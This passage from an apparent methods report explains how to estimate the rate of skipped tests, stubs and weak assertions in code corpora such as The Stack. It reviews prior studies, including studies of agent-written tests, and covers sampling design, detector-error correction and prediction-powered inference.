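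The third step would have removed nearly all skipped tests and weak assertions, as well as the most common kind of stub, before the code reached the checker. The team also deleted all inline comments, including any `TODO` that would help an annotator recognise a placeholder. The 4.98% is therefore a rate of other faults in documented, fairly short production functions.

The discarded functions would be more useful here than the ones that remained. Judging from the rounded totals, the third step appears to have removed about a million functions, though the rounding means the number could be anywhere from near zero to near two million. They include both tests and `pass` functions, in unknown proportions. Improta and colleagues published their scripts, so another researcher could change this step to count the `pass` functions before dropping them. That would give a stub rate for The Stack, at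 least for functions with a docstring of ten words or more. Many of the `pass` functions would be stubs by the codebook's definition, since their docstrings describe behaviour that their bodies lack.

The checker was Semgrep, with 686 rules for Python. Of these, 582 concern security, but security faults affected only about 20% of the flagged functions. Violations of the 24 good-practice rules made up about 53% of the total, most often because a function opened a file without specifying the text encoding. Maintainability faults, such as useless code, affected about 20% of flagged functions, and correctness faults about 6%. A further 0.84% of all functions had syntax errors.

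A few common rules can evidently account for most of a reported fault rate. Improta and colleagues compare their figure with earlier work by Siddiq and colleagues, who used a different checker, PyLint, on three other datasets and found faults in 39% to 97% of functions. The most common faults in the earlier work were bad indentation and overlong lines, which could hardly occur in the newer study because the team had reformatted every function. A study of skipped tests could similarly report a much higher rate if it also counted conditional skips.

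To check Semgrep's accuracy, two of the researchers read 400 randomly chosen reported faults, and a third settled their disagreements. They judged 97.75% of the reports correct. This measures only precision, because nobody read the functions that Semgrep had left unflagged. In a separate experiment by Improta, Semgrep found about 60% of the planted insecure snippets. If it also found 60% of the faulty functions in The Stack, their true share would be about 8% instead of 5%.

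### Training on the cleaned functions

Improta and colleagues then fine-tuned two versions of DeepSeek-Coder, a small open model with 1.3 billion parameters. They trained one on all 4.41 million functions and the other on the 4.16 million left after removing those with faults or syntax errors. Each version wrote the same 551,641 functions from descriptions and signatures, and the team checked the results with Semgrep. They also tested both versions on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests.

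| | Before fine-tuning | Trained on all functions | Trained on cleaned functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functions with a fault | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with a syntax error | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
| HumanEval problems solved | 39% | 51% | 50% |

Removing about 6% of the training examples cut the share of faulty functions by 63%, with no clear loss of correctness. This is good evidence that a code model learns faults from its training examples, because the two training runs differed in little else. But Semgrep was used both to select the functions to remove and to grade the output, so the experiment can't show whether other kinds of fault also became rarer.

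The model trained on all the functions produced a similar share of faulty functions (5.85%) to that in its training data (4.98%), but the number of faults per function nearly doubled, from 0.07 to 0.13. Maintainability faults rose from about 20% to 65% of the total. Most of the increase came from two mistakes that were rare in the training data: leaving the parentheses off a method call, and writing an `if` statement whose two branches do the same thing. A particular mistake can therefore be far more common in a model's output than in its training data, even when the overall rates are similar.

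The experiment also concerns fine-tuning rather than pretraining. Both versions started from a model that had already trained on two trillion tokens, mostly code of unknown quality, and some of the remaining 2.16% may come from that earlier training. This result doesn't show how much cleaning the pretraining data would help, or whether removing skipped tests would make a model skip fewer tests.

### How many projects have tests

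A researcher sampling repositories needs to know how many contain tests. *A Large-Scale Study on the Usage of Testing Patterns* (Gonzalez, Santos and colleagues, 2017) found tests in 14,153 of 82,447 GitHub projects (17.17%), excluding empty projects and duplicate forks. It counted a file as a test if the file imported one of 251 testing frameworks and contained a typical testing keyword. The projects had 399,940 test files in total.

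The share depends strongly on size:

| Lines of code in the project | Projects | Share with tests |
|---|---|---|
| Under 1,000 | 38,379 | 8.4% |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 25,425 | 16.5% |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 13,322 | 31% |
| Over 100,000 | 5,321 | 67.2% |

The counts behind these percentages add up to 15,119 projects with tests, not 14,153, which would make the overall share 18.3%. This discrepancy is small compared with the other uncertainties. The projects covered 48 languages, but Gonzalez and colleagues detected testing frameworks in only nine of them. The nine did not include Go or Rust, which both have built-in testing tools. In Python, the rule misses pytest files that contain only plain functions, because these don't have to import pytest. The team checked its test finder on 20 projects and found no errors, but a sample that small could easily miss an error rate of 10%.

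A share of projects can't be converted directly into a share of files, because large projects were only 6% of the sample but each contributes far more files to a corpus than a small project does. The share with tests also depends heavily on which projects are chosen. In Rao and colleagues' selection of active Python repositories with at least ten stars, 43% had tests. The 17% is probably the better guess for a corpus with no minimum number of stars, though it is nine years old and doesn't measure how many of the tests are skipped or weak.

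### Passing tests with assertions that never ran

Martinez and colleagues executed the test suites of 67 Java projects and found 427 passing tests, from 26 of the projects, in which at least one assertion never ran and so could not fail. In 253 of these tests, the assertion was in an `if` branch that the test never took. Another 48 tests returned early. A further 110 had other causes, such as an assertion inside a loop over a list that was always empty.

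The remaining 16 tests contained an assertion written to fail, such as `assertTrue(false)`, which programmers put on a line that a passing test should never reach. Some of the 253 may also be harmless. A test in the Streamex library has one set of assertions for Java 9 and another for other versions, so only one set can run on any given machine. The tool gives such tests a special label, but the published table doesn't separate them from the rest.

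Even without these doubts, 427 can't be converted to a rate, because Martinez and colleagues don't report how many tests they ran. The rate would be 3.2% if the projects averaged 200 tests each, and 0.6% if they averaged 1,000. The projects were also far from typical. Each had more than 1,000 stars and 100 forks, and used JUnit 4 and the build tool Maven.

Of the 427 cases, 111 were in the planning program OptaPlanner and 275 (64%) were in just five projects. A corpus sample that happened to include or miss one such project could give a very different rate. A static detector would also classify most of the 427 as ordinary tests with proper assertions, so any rate it reports for tests that check too little will leave these out.

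None of these studies reports what share of tests programmers have skipped. The nearest figure is a by-product of the PyNose evaluation. Across 37 hand-labelled files, three groups of tests had a skip marker, so at most three files (8%) were affected. With so few cases, the true share of affected files in similar projects could plausibly be anywhere from well below 1% to over 20%. Labelling a few hundred test files from the corpus itself would give a much better first estimate.

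### Tests written by coding agents

Newer corpora also contain tests written by AI coding agents. The crawl for v3 of The Stack ended in August 2025, when agents were already submitting many pull requests. Milanese and colleagues collected merged pull requests from 391 Java repositories between January 2025 and April 2026 and found that agents' contributions became common only from mid-2025. Of the pull requests involving agents, 40% dated from the last two months of that period. They also cite a survey by Robbes and colleagues that found traces of coding agents in 22% to 29% of 128,018 active GitHub repositories by February 2026. Tests written by agents are therefore probably a small part of v3 and will be a much larger part of the next crawl.

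The effect of agent-written tests on a corpus rate depends on their share of the test files as well as their quality. Suppose 20% of human-written test files have weak or missing checks, compared with 60% of agent-written ones. If agents wrote 2% of the test files, the overall rate would be 20.8%. If they wrote 25%, it would be 30%, even though the rate within each group stayed the same.

Two studies of AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, counted different things and reported very different rates. Banik found weak or missing checks in 80.2% of changes to test files. Jhanglani, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Test Presence*, rated 14.30% of agents' assertions as weak.

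Suppose that, of ten changes to test files, eight contain no assertions and two contain five each. If one of those ten assertions is weak, the share of weak assertions is 10%, but 80% of the changes have no check. The 10% figure leaves out those eight changes because it counts only assertions.

Banik's rate also covers only the lines an agent added. If an agent renames a variable in a test file full of good assertions, the change may contain no assertion and count as weak. Newly created files avoid this problem, since the change is the whole file. Among these, the share with no strong check ranged from 33% for Claude Code to 82% for OpenAI's Codex. These figures are closer to what a file-based corpus study would measure, though purely Boolean assertions still count as weak.

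Banik covers December 2024 to July 2025, which fits the v3 crawl well. The sample fits less well, because every repository had at least 100 stars and Codex supplied 65% of the pull requests. Banik also includes unmerged pull requests, whereas a snapshot of a project's main branch contains only merged code. Projects merged 72.6% of the pull requests with only weak or missing checks, but 59.7% of those with several kinds of strong check. After adjustment for size, agent and other factors, strong checks were associated with a better chance of merging. The unadjusted rates still matter for a corpus because they determine which tests end up in the repository, so the merged tests may be somewhat weaker than the proposed ones.

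Jhanglani and colleagues compared 179,732 Python files from agents with 24,941 from people. They rated 11.92% of people's assertions and 14.30% of agents' assertions as weak. But their program recognised assertions in only 1,730 of the human files (7%) and 29,353 of the agent files (16%), because it could not handle the plain `assert` statements that pytest users write. Jhanglani and colleagues acknowledge that this invalidates a direct comparison between people and agents. The remaining files also can't be used to estimate how many tests lack assertions, because that would wrongly count 93% of the human files as having none.

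The percentages are still a rough guide to *unittest*-style assertions, although the definition of a weak assertion behind them differs from the codebook's. Jhanglani and colleagues count `assertIn` and most uses of `assertFalse` as weak, but checking that a particular name is in a list can be quite strict.

Banik had no human-written tests for comparison, so the 80.2% doesn't show that agents test less carefully than people. Milanese and colleagues compared agents' and people's tests within the same repositories. For tests of equal length, the odds that a newly added test had an explicit check were 1.71 times as high in pull requests with agent involvement as in those without. Converting this odds ratio to a prevalence requires a starting rate. If 90% of people's new tests had an explicit check, the ratio would correspond to about 94% for agents, and if 50% did, to about 63%. The study's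 definition of an explicit check excludes assertions inside helper methods, so part of the difference could reflect how often people and agents use helpers.

These repositories are closer to The Stack in popularity, with a median of only three stars. But each had at least ten merged pull requests with agent involvement and at least ten without, which excludes most student projects and abandoned code.

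For a study of weakened assertions, the most useful figure from Milanese and colleagues may be the share of modified test methods for which they found both the old and the new version. They found both for 394,610 out of 429,281 methods (92%), so a similar study should expect to lose roughly one in twelve. They then recorded whether a change had removed a test's last explicit check. That rule is easy to automate, but it misses a change from `assertEquals(41.97, total)` to `assertTrue(total > 0)`, because an assertion remains.

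*Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026) examined how often agents change tests at all, and found test changes in 49.6% of 4,387 Java and Python pull requests that modified production code. Among the Python pull requests that changed both code and tests, only 22.5% had test changes that increased the share of newly added lines run by the test suite. Neither percentage is a rate of weak or skipped tests. A test that doesn't run the new lines can't check them, but it may still be a good test of other code.

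### What each count can supply

The table gives the most useful planning value from each source. The 2,900 projects in the second row come from dividing 500 by 17.17%.

| Source | Population and unit | Planning value | Why it is not a corpus rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Improta and colleagues | 4.4 million documented Python functions from The Stack | About 1% of functions have syntax errors; no value for skips or stubs | Excludes tests and `pass` functions |
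| Gonzalez and colleagues | 82,447 GitHub projects | 17% have tests, so finding 500 such projects means drawing about 2,900 | Counts projects, not files, and misses tests in many languages |
| Martinez and colleagues | Passing tests in 67 popular Java projects | Expect a few projects to supply most cases, and sample many projects | No total number of tests |
| Banik | New test files from agents, in projects with 100 or more stars | 33% to 82% have weak or missing checks | Agents only, and a broader definition of "weak" |
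| Jhanglani and colleagues | Recognised assertions in Python pull requests | 12% to 14% of *unittest*-style assertions are weak | Misses plain `assert` statements |
| Milanese and colleagues | Modified test methods in 391 Java repositories | 92% can be paired with their earlier version | Covers only tests that somebody changed |
| *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* | 4,387 agent pull requests that change production code | About half also change tests | Measures the presence of test changes, not what the tests check |

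## Drawing a sample and correcting the estimate

Running a detector on every file in a corpus removes sampling error, the uncertainty from looking at only some of the files, but it doesn't correct the detector's mistakes. The detector in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 99%, flags 1.94% of test functions when 1% are skipped, however much of the corpus it scans. On a random sample of 38,000 functions, the usual 95% interval around that figure is 1.80% to 2.08%. On 3.8 million functions, it is 1.93% to 1.95%. The larger sample narrows the interval, but neither interval includes the true rate of 1%.

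Detector error can easily add more uncertainty than sampling error. *Exact Inference for Disease Prevalence* (2020) reanalysed a survey of coronavirus antibodies in Santa Clara, California, in which 1.5% of people tested positive. The 95% interval was 1.11% to 1.97% accounting only for sampling error, and 0.20% to 3.50% after also accounting for errors in the test.

People therefore have to label some of the files. Labeling is expensive, so most of the design work goes into getting a good estimate from few labels.

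### How many files to read

Suppose for now that every file in the sample gets a correct label. In a simple random sample, every possible set of $n$ files is equally likely. To estimate a rate $p$ to within a margin $d$ at 95% confidence, the sample needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

files. For a rate of 1% and a margin of 0.1 percentage points, this gives $3.84 \times 0.0099 / 0.000001$, or about 38,000 files. The size of the corpus doesn't appear in the formula, so 38,000 files are enough for ten million or ten billion, provided the sample is random.

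The researcher has to guess $p$ beforehand, from the planning values above or from a small pilot sample. A margin of 0.5 percentage points hardly matters if the rate is 20%, but it is five times as large as a rate of 0.1%. *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events* (2021) recommends setting the margin relative to the rate, at between a tenth and a half of it. For a rate of 1%, a margin of half the rate needs about 1,500 files, and a fifth of the rate needs 9,500. For a rate of 0.1%, a margin of a tenth of the rate needs about 384,000.

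### Files from the same repository

The formula assumes that each file adds independent information. Files from one repository often don't, because the same people wrote them with the same habits. In Martinez and colleagues' study of assertions that never ran, five projects supplied 64% of the cases.

If a researcher draws repositories at random and takes $m$ files from each, the variance of the estimate grows by the design effect,

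$$1 + (m-1)\rho,$$

where $\rho$ is the intra-cluster correlation. It is 0 if files from the same repository are no more alike than files from different ones, and 1 if all the files in a repository agree. With an overall rate of 1% and $\rho = 0.1$, finding a skipped test in one file raises the chance of finding one in another file from the same repository from 1% to about 11%.

With 20 files per repository and $\rho = 0.1$, the design effect is $1 + 19 \times 0.1 = 2.9$, and the 38,000 files become about 110,000. Other choices of $m$ give the following:

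| Files per repository | Design effect | Files needed | Repositories needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 38,000 | 38,000 |
| 5 | 1.4 | 53,000 | 10,600 |
| 20 | 2.9 | 110,000 | 5,500 |
| 100 | 10.9 | 415,000 | 4,100 |

Going from 20 files per repository to 100 nearly quadruples the number of files to read but reduces the number of repositories by only about a quarter. The value $\rho = 0.1$ is an assumption, and a pilot study should estimate $\rho$ separately for each pattern. It may be high for skips, since one line can skip every test in a file and programmers may add that line to many files at once.

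Repositories also differ in size. For unequal clusters, *The impact of clustering binary data on relative risk* (2022) averages $1+(m_j-1)\rho$ over the clusters, weighting each by its size $m_j$, which here is the number of files in a repository. If half the repositories supply 2 files and half supply 38, the mean is still 20 files per repository, but the design effect rises from 2.9 to 4.5.

The design effect comes from choosing repositories first. Someone who picks individual files at random from a complete list can use the simple formula, however clustered the skipped tests are. Sampling by repository can still make sense because the training release of The Stack v3 stores whole repositories together, and annotators sometimes need another file from the same project, for example to check what a custom skip marker does.

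### Strata and weights

Stratified sampling means dividing the corpus into groups, or strata, and drawing a separate random sample from each. Four divisions are useful here:

- Language, because each language needs its own detector rules and its own rate.
- Stars, because a plain random sample would contain few files from popular projects.
- Date, since coding agents wrote more of the recent tests. Repository creation dates are the simpler choice, though an old repository can contain new files.
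- Test-file status. Most of the sample should come from files that the rules identify as tests, but some should come from the rest, to find the tests that the rules missed.

If stratum $h$ contains $N_h$ of the corpus's $N$ files and has an estimated rate of $\hat p_h$, the overall estimate is

$$\hat p = \sum_h \frac{N_h}{N}\,\hat p_h.$$

Suppose a corpus has 900,000 test files in repositories with fewer than ten stars and 100,000 in more popular ones. A researcher labels 5,000 from each group and finds skipped tests in 0.8% of the first and 2% of the second. The overall rate is $0.9 \times 0.8\% + 0.1 \times 2\% = 0.92\%$. Pooling the 10,000 files without weights would give 1.4%, because half the sample came from a tenth of the corpus.

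Equal samples give a good estimate for each stratum but make the overall estimate less precise. The margin of error for the overall estimate of 0.92% is about 0.23 percentage points, compared with 0.19 for a simple random sample of 10,000 files. If only the overall rate matters, the larger stratum should get most of the labels.

A sample that takes 20 files from every repository needs weights too. Each sampled file represents 50 files in a repository with 1,000 test files, but only two in a repository with 40. Without weights, the result is close to an average over repositories rather than the share of files.

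### Why the first shards are not a random sample

Large datasets are split into many files, called shards, which may not be in random order, so counts from the first few may not represent the whole dataset. BigCode's *the stack dedup*, the page for the deduplicated release of v1, shows a separate directory for each language, so the first shards could easily contain only one or two languages. Other datasets may be ordered by date, size or owner. Hugging Face's example code for the full release of v3 reads only the first metadata file, which is fine for learning the format but may not give a representative sample.

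Shuffling a data stream doesn't entirely solve this. According to Hugging Face's *Datasets documentation*, the shuffle function for streamed data shuffles the order of the shards and picks examples at random from a buffer, which holds 1,000 by default. The first few thousand examples may therefore still all come from a handful of shards.

In v3, every file with captured text has an identifier, which is a hash of its contents written in effectively random hexadecimal digits. Selecting the identifiers that start with `000` gives a reproducible sample of about one in 4,096 distinct files from the whole corpus. Identical copies share an identifier, so they enter the sample together. A researcher who wants to count every copy can instead sample by a hash of the repository name and file path.

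### Correcting for the detector's mistakes

The files that a detector flags are a mixture of true cases it caught and non-cases it flagged wrongly. If $P$ is the true rate, $Se$ the sensitivity and $Sp$ the specificity, the observed rate is

$$R = Se\,P + (1-Sp)(1-P).$$

Collecting the terms in $P$ gives $R = (Se+Sp-1)P + (1-Sp)$, and solving for $P$ gives

$$P = \frac{R + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}.$$

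This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, which Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests. With an observed rate of 1.94%, a sensitivity of 0.95 and a specificity of 0.99, the corrected rate is $0.0094/0.94 = 1\%$, which matches the true rate. About half of this detector's flags are wrong, but the correction still works because it depends only on how many are wrong on average.

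The size of the correction depends on how common the pattern is. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026) scanned add-on packages for AI agents for security vulnerabilities and flagged 26.1% of them. A check of 200 packages found a sensitivity of 82.5% and a specificity of 94.2%, which gave a corrected rate of 26.5%, because the false positives and false negatives nearly cancelled out. If only 1% of the packages had been vulnerable, the same scanner would have flagged about 6.6%.

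For rare patterns, nearly everything depends on the specificity. Here is the corrected rate for the same 1.94% of flags and a sensitivity of 0.95:

| Specificity | Corrected rate |
|---|---|
| 0.980 | −0.06% |
| 0.985 | 0.47% |
| 0.990 | 1.00% |
| 0.995 | 1.52% |

Raising the specificity by one percentage point, from 0.985 to 0.995, triples the estimate. The estimate in the first row is impossible because, with a specificity of 0.980, false alarms alone would come to about 2%, more than the detector flagged. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification* that such a result means the assumed error rates don't fit the data. The validation sample may have been too small or too different from the corpus.

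Their own example shows how imprecise a small validation sample can make the corrected estimate. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. The correction reduced this to 2.4%. However, the specificity was estimated from just 32 uninfected people, one of whom had tested positive, and the standard error of the corrected rate was 3.7 percentage points. The 95% interval therefore runs from zero to almost 10%.

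The variance formula shows where the uncertainty comes from. With $n$ scanned files, $m_1$ labelled true cases and $m_0$ labelled non-cases,

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat P) = \frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{R(1-R)}{n} + \frac{P^2\,Se(1-Se)}{m_1} + \frac{(1-P)^2\,Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0}\right].$$

Scanning more files shrinks only the first term. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) point out in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that with unlimited scanning, the length of the interval depends entirely on the labelled examples. When $P$ is 1%, the factor $P^2$ makes the second term tiny, so the labelled non-cases matter most. In this example, getting the corrected rate to within 0.1 percentage points takes about 42,000 labelled non-cases. Labelling a simple random sample of 38,000 functions would give the same precision without the detector. Lee and colleagues find that the correction saves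 the most labels when the true rate is near 50%.

The formula is approximate. *Comparison of Bayesian and frequentist methods for prevalence estimation under misclassification* notes that the normal-approximation interval Rogan and Gladen suggested performs poorly. Lee and colleagues use an adjusted version. *Confidence Intervals for Prevalence Estimates from Complex Surveys with Imperfect Assays* (Bayer, Fay and Graubard, 2022) provides an interval that also handles strata and weights.

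For clustered data, resampling is often easier. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it to estimate how often different reviewers of a scientific paper made similar points. The same procedure would work for repositories:

1. Draw as many repositories as the original sample had, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all. Calculate the observed rate from their files.
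2. Draw new values of sensitivity and specificity at random, with a spread that matches the number of labels behind each.
3. Apply the correction, and repeat 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

### Error rates from the wrong place

The sensitivity and specificity must apply to the files under study and use the same unit as the observed rate. *Catching One in Five* (2026) warns against combining a sensitivity measured per pattern with an observed rate per conversational turn. The equivalent mistake in a code corpus would be to correct a rate per file with error rates per function. If a detector wrongly flags 1% of ordinary test functions and ordinary files contain ten each, it will flag nearly 10% of those files, so a specificity of 0.99 per function becomes about 0.90 per file.

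Borrowing error rates is especially risky in comparisons. Suppose that 1% of tests are skipped in both Python and Java, but the detector's specificity is 0.990 for Python and 0.985 for Java. It flags 1.94% of Python tests and 2.44% of Java tests. If a researcher measures specificity only on Python and applies it to both languages, the corrected rates are 1.0% for Python and 1.5% for Java, even though the true rates are equal.

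Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found this kind of error when an AI model graded other models' answers. Fiedler measures a grader's quality by $J = Se + Sp - 1$, the denominator of the Rogan-Gladen correction. The bias from borrowed error rates grows in proportion to $1/J$. One grader had a $J$ of 0.09 on one model's biology answers and 0.38 on another's. On these questions, using the same correction for both models put them in the wrong order with high confidence. Fiedler recommends reporting $J$ for each group, with its uncertainty, before trusting a corrected comparison.

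### A two-phase design

A better use of labels is to choose them according to what the detector flagged. In the first phase, the program scans all the files. In the second, people label one random sample of the flagged files and another of the unflagged ones. Here is an invented example with a million test files:

| | Files | Labelled | True cases found | Estimated true cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
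| Flagged | 30,000 | 500 | 400 (80%) | 24,000 |
| Not flagged | 970,000 | 2,000 | 4 (0.2%) | 1,940 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 2,500 | | 25,940 (2.59%) |

This is a stratified estimate with the detector's answer as the stratum. Its variance is

$$0.03^2 \times \frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500} + 0.97^2 \times \frac{0.002 \times 0.998}{2000} \approx 0.29 \times 10^{-6} + 0.94 \times 10^{-6}.$$

The standard error is 0.11 percentage points, so the 95% interval is about 2.4% to 2.8%.

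Three-quarters of the variance comes from the unflagged files, even though they contain few of the true cases, because each case found among them represents 485 files, compared with 60 for each case among the flagged files. Labelling another 500 flagged files would reduce the margin of error only from 0.22 to 0.20 percentage points. The split between 500 and 2,000 labels is close to the best for this total.

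The same labels also give the detector's error rates. The detector caught an estimated 24,000 of 25,940 cases, a sensitivity of 92.5%. The 2.59% estimate doesn't rely on error rates measured elsewhere, which is its main advantage over a Rogan-Gladen correction that does.

Researchers sometimes label only what the detector flags. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) looked for test problems that had leaked into the training data of the StarCoder models. Their program compared 1.7 trillion pairs of texts and flagged 6,643 possible duplicates, and two annotators checked each one. Such labels give only a minimum count, because they leave out any duplicates the program missed. With that many pairs, a random sample of unflagged ones would almost certainly contain no duplicates. The same design on the invented test files would give a minimum of 2.4%.

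Labelling too few unflagged files can be just as misleading. If the annotators had read only 500 of them, they would have had a 37% chance of finding no missed cases. The estimate would then be 2.4%, with an apparent interval of 2.3% to 2.5%, which excludes the estimate from the larger sample. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (Webber, 2012) describes this problem in searches for legal documents, where a team checking its own search can look better by taking a smaller sample.

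The million files may themselves be a sample from a larger corpus. Choosing them individually at random adds almost nothing to the uncertainty. But if they came from 5,000 repositories with 200 test files each, and $\rho$ is 0.1, the margin of error grows from 0.22 to 0.26 percentage points.

### A better interval for four cases

The interval of 2.4% to 2.8% relies on the normal approximation, which treats the error as a symmetric bell curve. The approximation is reasonable for 400 cases out of 500 but poor for 4 out of 2,000. For the missed cases alone, it gives an interval of 0.004% to 0.40%. If the true share were 0.004%, the chance of finding four or more cases in 2,000 files would be about two in a million, so the lower end is far too low. The upper end is also too low. The Wilson interval, which did best in *Binomial confidence intervals for rare events*, is 0.08% to 0.51%.

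Bayer and colleagues cite simulations in which the standard interval, nominally 95%, contained the true rate less than 85% of the time for some rates below 2%. Webber compared several methods for a design like this one, with separate samples of retrieved and unretrieved documents. The recommended method gives each group a probability distribution for its share of true cases, adding half a case and half a non-case to the counts. A program then draws repeatedly from both distributions and combines the results. When the samples are small compared with the groups, ordinary beta distributions are close enough:

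```python
import numpy as np

rng = np.random.default_rng(1)
flagged = rng.beta(400.5, 100.5, 1_000_000)
unflagged = rng.beta(4.5, 1996.5, 1_000_000)
rate = 0.03 * flagged + 0.97 * unflagged
print(np.percentile(rate, [2.5, 97.5]))
```

The better interval is about 2.42% to 2.88%, compared with 2.38% to 2.81% from the normal approximation. It extends further above the estimate than below it because four observed cases are compatible with an expected count of ten but hardly with an expected count of zero. The two intervals differ most at the upper end, so the normal approximation understates how common the pattern could be.

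The detector's sensitivity is much less certain than the overall rate. The same calculation puts it between about 84% and 97%. *The shortest confidence interval for the weighted sum of two Binomial proportions* (2019) is part of the work on exact intervals for estimates of this form, which can be used instead of simulation.

### Prediction-powered inference

Researchers in machine learning have a more general method for combining many automatic labels with a few human ones. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, introduced it as a way to get valid intervals without any assumptions about the program that makes the predictions. For a rate, the estimate is

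$$\hat P = R + (H - D),$$

where $R$ is the share of all files that the detector flags, $H$ is the share of the labelled files that people judge to be true cases, and $D$ is the share of those same labelled files that the detector flags. The difference $H - D$ is the detector's average error on the labelled files. Mozer (2026), in *PPI is the Difference Estimator*, shows that survey statisticians have used the same formula since the 1970s.

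The formula assumes that the labelled files are a simple random sample, but the two-phase example deliberately oversampled flagged files. Its 2,500 labels include 100 false alarms and 4 misses, for an average error of −3.84%. Adding this to the detector's 3% would give an impossible rate of −0.84%. *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys* (2026) describes a version with survey weights, in which the errors among flagged files contribute $0.03 \times (-20\%) = -0.6$ percentage points and those among unflagged files contribute $0.97 \times 0.2\% = 0.194$. The estimate is then $3 - 0.6 + 0.194 = 2.594\%$, the same as the two-phase result.

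Prediction-powered inference is most useful when the detector gives a probability instead of a yes or no, as a language model might when reading doubtful files. $R$ and $D$ are then averages of those probabilities. Prediction-powered inference can still waste labels if the predictions are poor. *PPI++* (2023) therefore multiplies the predictions by a factor $\lambda$, set to make the interval as narrow as possible. With $\lambda = 0$, the estimate does not use the detector.

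The differences are large for rare patterns. The table applies the standard variance formulas to the detector with 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, a true rate of 1% and unlimited scanning. It shows how many human labels each method needs for a margin of 0.1 percentage points:

| Method | Labels needed |
|---|---|
| Label a random sample and ignore the detector | 38,000 |
| Rogan-Gladen, with error rates from a random sample | 45,000 |
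| Prediction-powered inference, random sample | 40,000 |
| *PPI++*, random sample | 21,000 |
| Two-phase design with the best split | 3,900 |

In the first four methods, most labels go to unflagged functions, which almost never show the pattern. The two-phase design oversamples flagged functions, where the labels vary most. But planning on only 3,900 labels is too optimistic. About 2,700 of them would go to unflagged functions and would reveal only one or two cases the flagging missed, too few for a trustworthy interval. Labeling several times as many would be sensible. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) derives sample-size formulas for testing hypotheses with such estimates.

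Two mistakes can undo these gains. The first is using the same labelled files to improve the detector and then to correct its estimate. The detector will look more accurate on those files than on new ones, and *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that the intervals will be too narrow. The second is using a single correction for groups in which the detector errs differently, as in the comparison of Python and Java. Mozer shows that adding more labels does not change the resulting bias.

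The Rogan-Gladen estimator is still useful when the only labels come from a collection where the pattern occurs at a different rate. Lee and colleagues show that it remains unbiased in that case if the detector's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both collections, whereas prediction-powered inference generally becomes biased. It is hard to know whether sensitivity and specificity are the same without labelling some of the new files.

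### Patterns that nobody finds

A study may find no examples of a rare pattern, such as an object written to compare equal to anything so that a test will pass. If a random sample of $n$ files contains no cases, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about $3/n$ on the rate. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^n$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is roughly $3/n$.

If annotators read 3,000 test files and find no examples of a pattern, its rate could plausibly still be as high as 0.1%. In a corpus with ten million test files, that would be 10,000 files, enough for a model to learn from. If the files were sampled in clusters with a design effect of 2.9, the sample is equivalent to only about 1,030 independent files, and the upper limit rises to 0.29%.

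The rule applies to files that people have read, not to a corpus that a detector has scanned without flagging anything, because the detector may be unable to recognise the pattern. In *Catching One in Five*, an automated check flagged nothing in a batch of conversations where human reviewers confirmed 23 defects. The Rogan-Gladen correction can't help here. With $R = 0$, its numerator is $Sp - 1$, so the corrected rate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity.

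### A reporting checklist

The example entries continue the two-phase calculation, with invented details where it gave none.

| What to report | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Corpus, release and treatment of copies | The Stack v3, training release v3.0, one file per near-duplicate cluster |
| Pattern and unit | Python test files with at least one unconditional skip, as a share of all Python test files |
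| Sampling frame | 1,000,000 files that the path and import rules identify as tests, with the rules' recall on this corpus |
| Selection | Random samples from the lists of flagged and unflagged files, with the random seed, strata, weights and number of repositories |
| Detector | Exact version of the rules and of any language model; 30,000 files flagged (3.0%) |
| Human labels | True cases in 400 of 500 flagged files and 4 of 2,000 unflagged files, with the annotators' agreement table |
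| Undecidable files | Their number, and the rate if all or none of them are cases |
| Detector error, in the same unit | Sensitivity 92.5% (84% to 97%), specificity 99.4%, both per file |
| Estimate, interval and method | 2.59%, with a 95% interval of 2.42% to 2.88% from simulated beta distributions |
| Comparisons between groups | A separate set of labels for each language |
| Patterns sought but never found | The number of files that people read, and the upper limit from the rule of three |

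## How quality filters change the measured rate

A quality filter removes files that a corpus maker considers poor training material. It can be a rule about line length or a classifier trained to reproduce a language model's quality ratings. Few filters have anything to do with testing, but a filter changes the rate of skipped tests whenever it removes files with skipped tests more or less often than other files. Model developers often add their own filters, so a correct rate for The Stack can be wrong for the data a model was trained on.

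### The retention formula

Let $p$ be the share of files with a pattern before filtering. If the filter keeps a share $r_1$ of the files with the pattern and a share $r_0$ of the files without it, the rate afterwards is

$$p' = \frac{p\,r_1}{p\,r_1 + (1-p)\,r_0}.$$

With $p = 2\%$, $r_1 = 0.3$ and $r_0 = 0.6$, this gives $0.006/(0.006+0.588)$, or about 1.0%. Retention rates of 0.1 and 0.2 would give the same answer, because only the ratio $r_1/r_0$ matters. For a rare pattern, the filter multiplies the rate by roughly that ratio. Three filters in a row with a ratio of 0.9 each would multiply it by about 0.73.

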